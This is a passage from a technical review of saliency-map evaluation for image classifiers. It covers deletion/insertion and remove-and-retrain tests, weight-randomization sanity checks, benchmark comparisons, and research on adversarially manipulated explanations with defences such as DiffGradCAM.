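In the usual version, Petsiuk and colleagues reported hit rates of 87.3% for RISE and 80.0% for c-MWP with VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC. With ResNet-50 the methods were closer, at 90.6% for CAM, 89.2% for c-MWP and 88.9% for RISE. These rates are hard to judge without a chance level, because if an object fills 60% of the picture, a random point hits it 60% of the time.

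The bigger problem, as Draelos and Carin noted, is that a network may rely on an object's surroundings. If it recognizes a car partly by the road, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example, a map that correctly highlights the road scores poorly in the pointing game. A good object detector can produce a map that scores well even if the detector has no connection to the network.

When Kavak and Wachinger compared fifteen methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50, guided backpropagation placed the largest share of its top 1,000 pixels on the object (88.8%). But its map for the correct class was almost the same as its map for a random other class, with a similarity of 0.955, where 1 means identical. Such a map may be useful for finding the object, but it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

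### Removing pixels in the order of the map

A test of faithfulness has to involve the classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues compared saliency maps with occlusion maps, which record how the classifier's score changes as a patch slides over the image. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 PASCAL VOC images, the correlation with occlusion was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

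"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods because its maps correlated more strongly with occlusion maps. However, the correlation was weak, at 0.254. Occlusion maps also depend on the size and color of the patch that covers the image, so it is unclear how high even a perfect map would score.

Petsiuk and colleagues popularized two more direct tests, the deletion and insertion scores, which AHA optimizes. Each score is the area under the curve of class probability against the fraction of pixels removed (deletion) or restored (insertion). A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

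The table shows deletion for class s in the four-pixel classifier, with removed pixels painted black. It compares three pixel rankings. The first uses the CAM of s, which divides the score of s exactly among the pixels. The second uses the CAM of s minus the CAM of t, which divides the lead of s over t. The third uses the gradient map (2, 4, 4, 2), with ties broken by placing pixel 2 ahead of pixel 3 and pixel 4 ahead of pixel 1.

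| Ranking | Order of removal | Probability of s after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Area, one pixel per step | Area, two pixels per step | Area using the score of s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM of s | 2, 4, 1, 3 | 0.83, 0.45, 0.27, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.45 |
| CAM of s minus CAM of t | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.83, 0.45, 0.27, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 1.70 |
| Gradient | 2, 3, 4, 1 | 0.83, 0.45, 0.45, 0.27, 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 2.10 |

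The area under the curve is its average height when straight lines connect the points. For the CAM of s, it is (0.83/2 + 0.45 + 0.27 + 0.50 + 0.50/2) / 4 = 0.47.

When the test removes one pixel per step, the CAM of s comes last, behind a gradient map that ranks the blank pixel second. This happens because pixel 1 adds 1 to the score of s but 2 to the score of t, so removing it raises the probability of s from 0.27 to 0.50. With two pixels per step, the gradient map comes last and the other two tie. If the test measures the score of s instead of its probability, the CAM of s comes first. If removed pixels are filled with half-brightness gray instead of black, every removal raises the probability of s, so no ranking produces a falling curve.

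For the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings. For the insertion score, they started from a blurred image, which creates fewer misleading edges and gave every method a higher score.

| Method (ResNet-50, ImageNet) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
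|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also led on VGG-16, though a test that masks images probably favors a method that also masks them. Deletion and insertion also have the missing-pixel problem, because the values used to fill in missing pixels can themselves lower the probability.

### Retraining after removal

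In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average color, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because such pictures were unfamiliar to the first network.

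Hooker and colleagues therefore train new networks in their test, remove and retrain (ROAR). They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average color, and train five networks from scratch on each altered dataset. A better map should make accuracy fall further. As controls, they also rank pixels at random and with an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. Testing 18 methods on three collections of photographs takes about 1,350 training runs.

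Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean. The results were consistent across all three datasets.

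Other papers found similar problems with integrated gradients on CIFAR-10. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that the method satisfies completeness and sensitivity but fails to highlight the pixels that contribute most, so satisfying axioms does not remove the need for benchmarks. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until the 70% of pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest had been removed. Guided backpropagation had the same result, while Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best.

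The main objection to ROAR, which also applies to the retraining test of Shah and colleagues, is that it doesn't test the network that the maps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than those of a particular network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, the pixels may have been useless, or others may carry the same information. For example, if a network relies entirely on a dog's left eye, a map that highlights only that eye is correct, but ROAR would score it badly because a new network could learn to use the right eye.

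ROAR also favors smooth maps, a persistent bias reported in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, the paper's own method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed its maps, and then did about as well. A likely reason for this bias is that a new network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbors but not the middle of a large missing patch.

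Gradients and integrated gradients remove scattered pixels, as a random ranking does, so their failure to beat the random ranking is informative. Grad-CAM removes whole regions and might beat scattered random pixels even if its regions were in the wrong place, so randomly placed regions of the same size would be a fairer control.

### Information in the shape of the removed area

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises another objection, which is that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyze this leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

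I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered image is known. It is zero if the removed pixels have a special color, because the mask is then visible in the image.

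Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right, with equal odds, so that the class is worth one bit. A perfect map removes exactly the object. The remaining pixels then carry no information about the class, but the hole is on the left or the right, which gives away the full bit:

I(x′; C) = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1

A retrained network can be right every time by looking for the hole, so ROAR gives this map the worst possible result.

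The leak also helps to explain why the order of removal can change which map ranks best. With a good map, accuracy should fall quickly when researchers remove the most relevant pixels first and stay high when they remove the least relevant first. A mask that reveals the class raises accuracy in both cases, so it lowers a map's score in the first test and raises it in the second. Rong and colleagues found that the ranking of integrated gradients and two smoothed versions of it changed with the order of removal.

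An alternative called remove and debias (ROAD) fills in the removed pixels with noisy values that make the mask hard to recognize. The results from the two orders of removal then agreed much better. The altered images were also similar enough to the original network's training data that retraining hardly changed the results. Skipping retraining saves up to 99% of the computation and means that ROAD tests the same network that the maps explain.

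*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds that ROAD is also biased toward blurry maps. This is plausible because ROAD's fill can restore an isolated pixel almost exactly from its neighbors, so removing scattered pixels does little damage even if they were important.

### Planted ground truth

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a dataset in which they know which inputs carry the information. Hooker and colleagues did this to check ROAR. Each example in their artificial data has 16 inputs and a label that depends on the sign of a hidden number z:

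x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only the first four inputs carry information about z. The vector d spreads one random number η over all the inputs, and ε is further noise.

Hooker and colleagues applied the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative inputs first, to a linear model. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to go. They conclude that retraining is needed to evaluate the ranking correctly.

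The best linear model for these data gives weight to all 16 inputs, because the 12 uninformative ones can be used to estimate η and help cancel it from the other four. The original model did use those 12 inputs, so the drop in accuracy without retraining correctly reflected their importance to it. The main objection to tests of this kind is that the planted truth identifies the inputs that contain information about the label, which are not always the inputs a trained model uses.

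Shah and colleagues dealt with this problem by checking that their networks ignored the uninformative block. An attack confined to one small region of a photograph similarly gives the classifier's output a known cause. But it is still unclear how far results from inputs made of two stacked blocks or 16 numbers apply to networks trained on varied photographs.

### Which methods lead in the 2026 benchmarks

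In the broadest recent comparison, from November 2026, Kavak and Wachinger ran fifteen methods in six settings, using photographs from three datasets (ImageNet, Oxford Pets and Flowers-102) and two networks (ResNet-50 and the transformer PVT-v2-B2). Three of their nine metrics concern the position of the object, one measures how similar the maps for two classes are, and the other five test faithfulness by removing pixels. One of these five, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of about 5% of the input values and checks whether the sum of the map's values for each set predicts how far the output drops. It therefore tests the size of the values in a map as well as their order.

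The table shows part of the results for ImageNet and ResNet-50.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation | Peak on object | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.134 | 0.126 | −0.001 | 89.4% | 0.955 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.202 | −0.006 | 89.9% | 0.873 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 0.124 | 0.162 | 0.003 | 71.9% | 0.474 |
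| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.055 | 70.0% | 0.541 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.031 | 77.3% | 0.489 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.107 | 0.123 | 0.045 | 87.4% | 0.552 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.064 | 0.174 | 0.060 | 82.5% | 0.308 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise baselines | 0.040 | 0.271 | 0.151 | 90.3% | 0.305 |

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM point at the object nearly as often as the best method, but their values are unrelated to how the classifier's output changes when pixels are removed. Gradient times input points at the object least often but does better than either on deletion and faithfulness correlation.

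When scores were averaged over all six settings, Kavak and Wachinger's proposed version with 16 noise baselines came first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. Gradient times input came first on monotonicity correlation. Guided integrated gradients came first on the share of top-ranked pixels that fall on the object, counting as many pixels as the object contains. The average faithfulness correlation of their version was still only 0.21.

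Kavak and Wachinger's method may owe part of its lead to the color that replaces removed pixels. They used the dataset's average color so as not to favor maps with a black baseline, but their noise images average to a middle gray, which is close to that color. This favors maps that measure contributions against gray, since maps made against black use a different reference from the test's. The benchmark also has no random ranking, and Guided Grad-CAM is its only method from the CAM family.

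A change to a saliency map can improve its score on one metric and worsen it on another. For ResNet-50 on pictures of pets, taking the absolute value of the gradient raised the insertion score from 0.177 to 0.396, a large improvement, but it also raised the deletion score from 0.179 to 0.197, which is worse.

The disagreement is sharper in the CVPR workshop benchmark by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They compared eleven methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and ten medical datasets with three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with text. Besides deletion and insertion, they used these metrics:

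- The performance information curve (PIC) restores the top regions of a blurred image and follows the class probability. A variant, AIC, checks whether the restored image gets the right class.
- Infidelity is how badly the map predicts the effect of random noise on the output.
- Sensitivity, in this benchmark, is how much the map itself changes when the image changes slightly.

The table gives the best and worst method on each metric for ResNet-50 and ImageNet, from the benchmark's supplement.

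| Metric | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Grad-CAM, 0.630 | Random-direction integrated gradients, 0.149 |
| Deletion | Guided integrated gradients, 0.038 | Grad-CAM, 0.165 |
| PIC | Grad-CAM, 0.724 | Random-direction integrated gradients, 0.370 |
| Infidelity | SmoothGrad, 0.075 | Occlusion, 0.090 |
| Sensitivity | Occlusion, 0.000 | SmoothGrad, 0.773 |

Grad-CAM scores best on insertion and worst on deletion. SmoothGrad scores best on infidelity and worst on sensitivity, while occlusion scores worst on infidelity and best on sensitivity. However, the infidelity scores differ little between methods and vary far more between images. Low sensitivity is also weak evidence of quality, because a map that never changed would score a perfect 0.

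Grad-CAM's results probably split because insertion suits coarse maps and deletion suits fine ones. Restoring one broad region soon produces something the classifier can recognize, whereas removing scattered pixels can disrupt the whole picture with few changes. Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, found a similar pattern for networks that outline objects. Insertion tended to favor broad maps, and a version of Grad-CAM scored best on that test, while a method that masks regions one at a time scored best on deletion.

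### When the network, the fill or the class changes

Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad ranked best overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. SmoothGrad was near the bottom on ViT-Base. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that averaging over noise removes artifacts from convolutional gradients but does harm in a transformer, whose gradients already combine information from the whole image. CLIP and ViT-Base have similar designs, so their different rankings suggest that training also affects which method does best.

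The rankings also depended on the type of image. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans. SmoothGrad was best for eye scans, guided backpropagation for skin images and plain gradients for ultrasound. With ViT-Base, Grad-CAM was best for ImageNet, CT, eye scans and microscopy. Kowsar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as the default for ViT-Base, and occlusion for CLIP on medical images.

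These recommendations are less certain than the finding that rankings vary. In the supplement, Grad-CAM's rank on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is 4.50, instead of the 2.67 in the main text, and guided backpropagation ranks first. PIC and AIC have identical values throughout the supplement, so one result counts twice in each average. According to the supplement, ResNet-50 assigned practically every image to one class in two of the medical datasets.

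One pair of results also shows how much chance affects the ranks. With CLIP on ImageNet, plain gradients and guided backpropagation have the same scores for insertion, deletion and PIC, probably because CLIP has no ReLUs for the guided rule to alter. Their maps should therefore be the same, but their average ranks in the main text are 5.83 and 7.50, a gap of 1.67 that is larger than many of the leads in the benchmark.

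Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (September 2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, varied the faithfulness test while keeping the network fixed. The network was a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and the test set had 116 scans. They computed deletion scores by replacing patches with black, white or the darkest value in each scan, and by attention masking, which stops the transformer from using the removed patches at all. In the table, gradient attention rollout is attention rollout with gradients added to make it class-specific, and Grad-SAM weights attention maps by gradients.

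| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches are replaced with black, every method scores within 0.01 of the random ranking, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When patches are removed by attention masking instead, all four methods clearly beat random. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so removing any patch probably disrupted the network so much that the choice of patch hardly mattered. A researcher who had tested only with black could have concluded that none of the maps was any good.

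The best-scoring method also depends on the fill. Gradient attention rollout leads with black, and Grad-CAM leads with white or the darkest value, although their confidence intervals overlap. The two methods tie with attention masking. Gradient attention rollout is ahead when only the first 30% of removals are counted (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM is ahead on insertion (0.637 against 0.621).

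The choice of class had a much larger effect. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM uses information about the class being explained. To remove this advantage, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score went from 0.336, tied for the best, to 0.475, the worst of the eight methods and close to the random 0.512. Grad-SAM now had the best score, 0.403, and simple last-layer attention scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from class information. But people use Grad-CAM without this averaging, so the poor result is no reason to avoid it for explaining a particular class.

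Poolpol and colleagues also say that results can depend on the size of the removed pieces and on whether the curve follows the predicted or the true class, but they tested neither. The choice of class matters whenever the network is wrong, and theirs was wrong on 43% of the test scans. Kavak and Wachinger, like Kowsar and colleagues, used only images that the network classified correctly, so the predicted and true classes were the same. Their rankings therefore don't show which method best explains a classifier's mistakes, even though explaining mistakes is one of the main reasons for making a saliency map.

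## Whether maps depend on the model and whether they can be manipulated

A saliency map should explain one classifier's score for one class. To be useful, it must therefore change when the classifier or class changes, and stay the same when the classifier's behavior stays the same. An edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness, meets only the second requirement because it draws the same outlines for an image whatever the classifier or class.

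### Randomizing the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, starting at the layer that computes the class scores and working down until all the weights were random. After each step, they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map.

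"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test in which a network is trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method produces similar maps for this network and a properly trained one, the maps can't show what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

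Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test: their maps showed no change even when every weight was random. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps changed but still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the map's values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the image (or its difference from a baseline), so the image stays visible in the map regardless of the other factor. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified during backpropagation respond to random weights.

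### Why an untrained network can draw outlines

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the outlines in saliency maps to convolution itself. They analyze a network that applies one small detector at every position, passes the results through a ReLU and sums them. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the detector weights applied to it at positions where the detector responds. In a uniform area, the detector responds everywhere or nowhere, so all pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, it responds on only one side, so the gradient differs.

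For example, suppose a row of six pixels has the values 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the detector computes three times the right pixel minus twice the left one for each neighboring pair. The result is positive for every pair except the one across the edge, where it is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1. The gradients of the four middle pixels are 1, 3, −2 and 1, so the two at the edge stand out, even though the detector's weights were arbitrary and not trained to find edges.

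In a deep network with random weights, positive and negative signals from many paths partly cancel, and the plain gradient looks like noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals at each ReLU, which probably limits this cancellation and leaves the pattern of active detectors visible. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet seem to partly reconstruct the input image.

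### How to score the similarity of two maps

Researchers can reach different conclusions about a method depending on how they compare its maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, made this objection in *A Note about*, their reply to *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* by Adebayo's group. Adebayo's group had taken the absolute value of each map before calculating rank correlations.

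Taking absolute values can hide a reversal in the sign of a map, as the four-pixel classifier shows. With a black baseline, the integrated gradients for class s are (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6). If randomization happened to change the weights of s from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1, the map would become (−1, −1.8, 0, −1.6). Every pixel that supported s would now count against it. The rank correlation between the two maps would be −1, but with absolute values it would be 1.

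Black pixels caused a second problem. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives them zero attribution whatever the network, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical handwritten digit image. Zeros in the same places raise the rank correlation between two maps. When Sundararajan and Taly set the same half of the entries to zero in two lists of random positive numbers, the correlation was above 0.8. Leaving out the black pixels lowered the correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps from nearly 1 to about 0.4, the same as they got by multiplying the image by random numbers. With the signs of the attributions restored, it fell to 0.

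*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports correlations between maps from trained and randomized networks, with and without the signs of the attributions. The signed correlation drops to zero, so integrated gradients does depend on the weights. But people often view the maps without signs, and may not notice that a map comes from an untrained network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to another measure, structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

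(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two patches of unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. A method that produced random dots would therefore pass the test with an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage over cleaner maps that has nothing to do with the network.

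Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but on SSIM its maps from the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

Binder and colleagues also object that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no top layer can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomization. Strong responses also tend to stay important. If one group of units responds ten times as strongly as another group of the same size, random weights give the weaker group the larger total contribution only about 6% of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around each block unchanged. Randomizing one layer of a 34-layer ResNet left the class scores clearly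 correlated with the old ones, so the map should have stayed similar too.

They advise using randomization as a pass-or-fail check and not ranking the methods that pass. They had noticed that guided backpropagation, which does badly in the weight test, beat gradients and integrated gradients in a test that covered patches with a blurred copy of the image. That advantage depends on the removal test, however. In Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark, guided backpropagation did slightly worse than absolute gradients on both deletion and insertion. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still reads more than a pass into the check, taking low similarity after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees".

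### Choosing images that can reveal a difference

In a picture of a single handwritten digit, almost any map will highlight the digit, because nothing else is there. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that this makes the weight test unfair. A trained network and an untrained one may both respond to the only object in the image, in which case their maps are similar because of the picture rather than the method.

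They built tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image combined two small photographs in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. A ResNet-18 learned this task with about 77% accuracy. In their examples, guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted both photographs for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

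This comparison is visual, but it is good evidence that guided backpropagation does more than filter edges. Its maps depend on what a network has learned to ignore. But Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark showed that they depend very little on the class being explained.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the weight test. One version averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the advantage that noisy maps have in the test. Gradient maps then looked less sensitive to the weights, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap between methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so this kind of noise explains a small part of the gap.

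Their other version drops the pairwise comparison. It measures how much more disordered a map becomes when all the weights are random:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here is low when most of a map's values fall into a few narrow ranges and high when they are spread out. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. A few established methods, including Grad-CAM, sometimes scored slightly below a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test scored 0.52–0.69 and the entropy version 0.55–0.74, only a small improvement.

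The maps from all the tested methods changed to some extent with the weights. The weight test can identify a method that ignores the network altogether, but it can't show which of the others is best.

### Do the maps differ between classes?

A test can also keep the network fixed and change the class being explained. *CASE* (Williamson, Dwyer and Ji, 2025) made two maps of each image, one for the class with the highest score and one for the runner-up, and measured the overlap between their top 5% of pixels. It then tested statistically whether the median overlap was below 50%. The table gives the p-values for ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly. A value below 0.05 counts as a pass.

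| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet, and that result depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues had used DenseNet's last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 feature maps are active for a typical class. This layer holds only part of the evidence, because DenseNet also feeds the outputs of earlier layers to the classifier. When they used the final normalization layer, which combines all the evidence, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM failed, and only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

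A correct map can fail this test. The two most likely classes are often similar, such as "green lizard" and "American chameleon", and the same lizard is evidence for both, so correct maps for the two classes would both highlight it. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, since two random maps would overlap by about 5% and pass easily. Williamson and colleagues found that Score-CAM, which passes on three networks, often gave identical or empty maps in the examples they looked at.

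CASE is the method they propose. It starts from the gradient γ of the class score with respect to the last feature maps. It then computes the average gradient c for the few classes that the network most often confuses with this one, and removes the part of γ that points along c:

γ − (γ·c / c·c) · c

The map is the sum of the feature maps weighted by this remainder, with negative values set to zero. In the four-pixel classifier, γ has the weights 2 and −1 for class s, and c has the weights 0 and 2 for class t. The remainder is (2, 0), which gives the map (2, 1.8, 0, 2). Pixel 1 ties for the highest value, although subtracting the map of t from the map of s gave it a negative value, so removing a direction is not the same as subtracting the evidence for the rival class.

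In real networks, CASE's maps differ more between classes, but they are not clearly more faithful. Williamson and colleagues blanked out the pixels that scored highest in each map and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. On DenseNet and ResNet, no method differed significantly from CASE. On VGG, the drop was 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM.

### Changing the map and keeping the prediction

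The second requirement is that a map should stay the same when the classifier's behavior does. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added a little random noise to a handwritten digit, and the maps from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically while the predicted probability barely changed.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for the most harmful change instead. Their attack looks for a small alteration δ that satisfies

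maximize the difference between map(x) and map(x + δ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε and the predicted class unchanged

One version of the attack lowers the map's scores for the pixels it originally ranked highest. Another moves the map's center of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the map on a region the attacker chooses. Each version alters the picture in up to 300 small steps. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the attack redirected plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to parts of the picture that people would not consider relevant, although the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

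To see how this is possible, consider a score of two inputs:

S = a + b + 200ab

At (0.02, 0) the gradient is (1, 5), so the second input looks five times as important as the first. At (0, 0.02) the gradient is (5, 1). A change too small to notice has reversed the map, while the score is 0.02 at both points.

The cause is the factor 200, which sets the curvature of the score, or how fast its gradient changes. With a factor of 2, the gradients would be (1, 1.04) and (1.04, 1), and nobody would see a difference. In general, a small change δ has these effects:

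gradient(x + δ) ≈ gradient(x) + Hδ

S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + gradient(x)·δ + ½ δ·Hδ

The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each input value changes. An attacker looks for a change to the image, δ, that makes Hδ large but hardly moves the score. A photograph with 150,528 input values gives the attacker a huge number of directions to try. Dombrowski and colleagues attributed manipulation to this kind of geometry in their 2019 paper, *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*.

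In a ReLU network, all the curvature is at the borders between linear pieces. An attack that follows gradients can't use such sudden jumps, so Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, while searching:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The images they found also worked against the original network.

A defender can use smoothing as well. The curvature of softplus is never more than β/4, so a map computed with a small β can't change as abruptly. SmoothGrad has a similar effect. In the four-pixel classifier, brightening pixel 2 from 0.45 to 0.51 lowers its gradient by 6 but its SmoothGrad value (with noise of 0.1) by only about 1.4. However, the smoothed map describes a smoothed classifier. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can also target the smoothed map, though each small change to the image will alter it less.

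Another defense is to train a network whose output changes less sharply in response to small input changes. These robust networks also tend to have clearer gradient maps. Clearer maps aren't necessarily harder to manipulate, although the network's gentler response could make them both clearer and harder to manipulate.

### Networks trained to show misleading maps

Someone who controls the network can manipulate its saliency maps by changing the weights, without altering the images. A developer might do this to hide that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't. Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that further training can make a network's maps misleading without hurting its accuracy. The maps can resemble those of another class or highlight the same meaningless area in every image.

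Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, made manipulated maps harder to spot. Their target, the salience-hoax activation map (SHAM), marks 28 of the 49 cells in a 7 × 7 grid, all toward the edges. They chose 28 cells so that the map would be about as spread out as an ordinary one. Its entropy is ln 28 ≈ 3.33, close to the average of 3.35 that earlier work had found for some networks trained with guidance on which image regions to use.

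They first used it on a seven-class task that involved distinguishing healthy living eyes from printed photographs, textured contact lenses and other cases. Networks trained toward the hoax map had an accuracy score of 0.977, compared with 0.972 for networks trained toward regions that people had marked as relevant. Grad-CAM highlighted the edges of the image for the hoax-trained networks, but nobody could have detected this from their accuracy score.

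Grad-CAM is exposed to this because it explains one class score, while the decision depends only on the differences between scores. DiffGradCAM applies the Grad-CAM procedure to a difference:

Δ = S(c) − [average of S(k) over all classes k other than c]

Two other versions subtract the highest rival score or a smooth approximation to it.

Adding the same quantity to every score leaves Δ unchanged. Suppose someone adds five times the second detector's total to both scores in the four-pixel classifier. The scores become 11.4 and 9.8, and the probability of s is still 0.83. Grad-CAM's map for s changes from (1, 1.8, 0, 1.6) to (6, 1.8, 0, 3.6), which moves pixel 1 from third place to first. DiffGradCAM's map is (0, 1.8, 0, 0.8) both before and after the addition. DiffGradCAM would also have been unaffected by the change that Lerma and Lucas made to VGG19.

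For ImageNet, Piland and colleagues trained each of four pretrained networks toward the hoax map for one pass through the data, then compared the maps from before and after. The table shows the average squared difference, so lower values mean less change.

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | Inception | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| HiResCAM | 0.134 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.083 |
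| Grad-CAM++ | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.148 |
| DiffGradCAM, average of rivals | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
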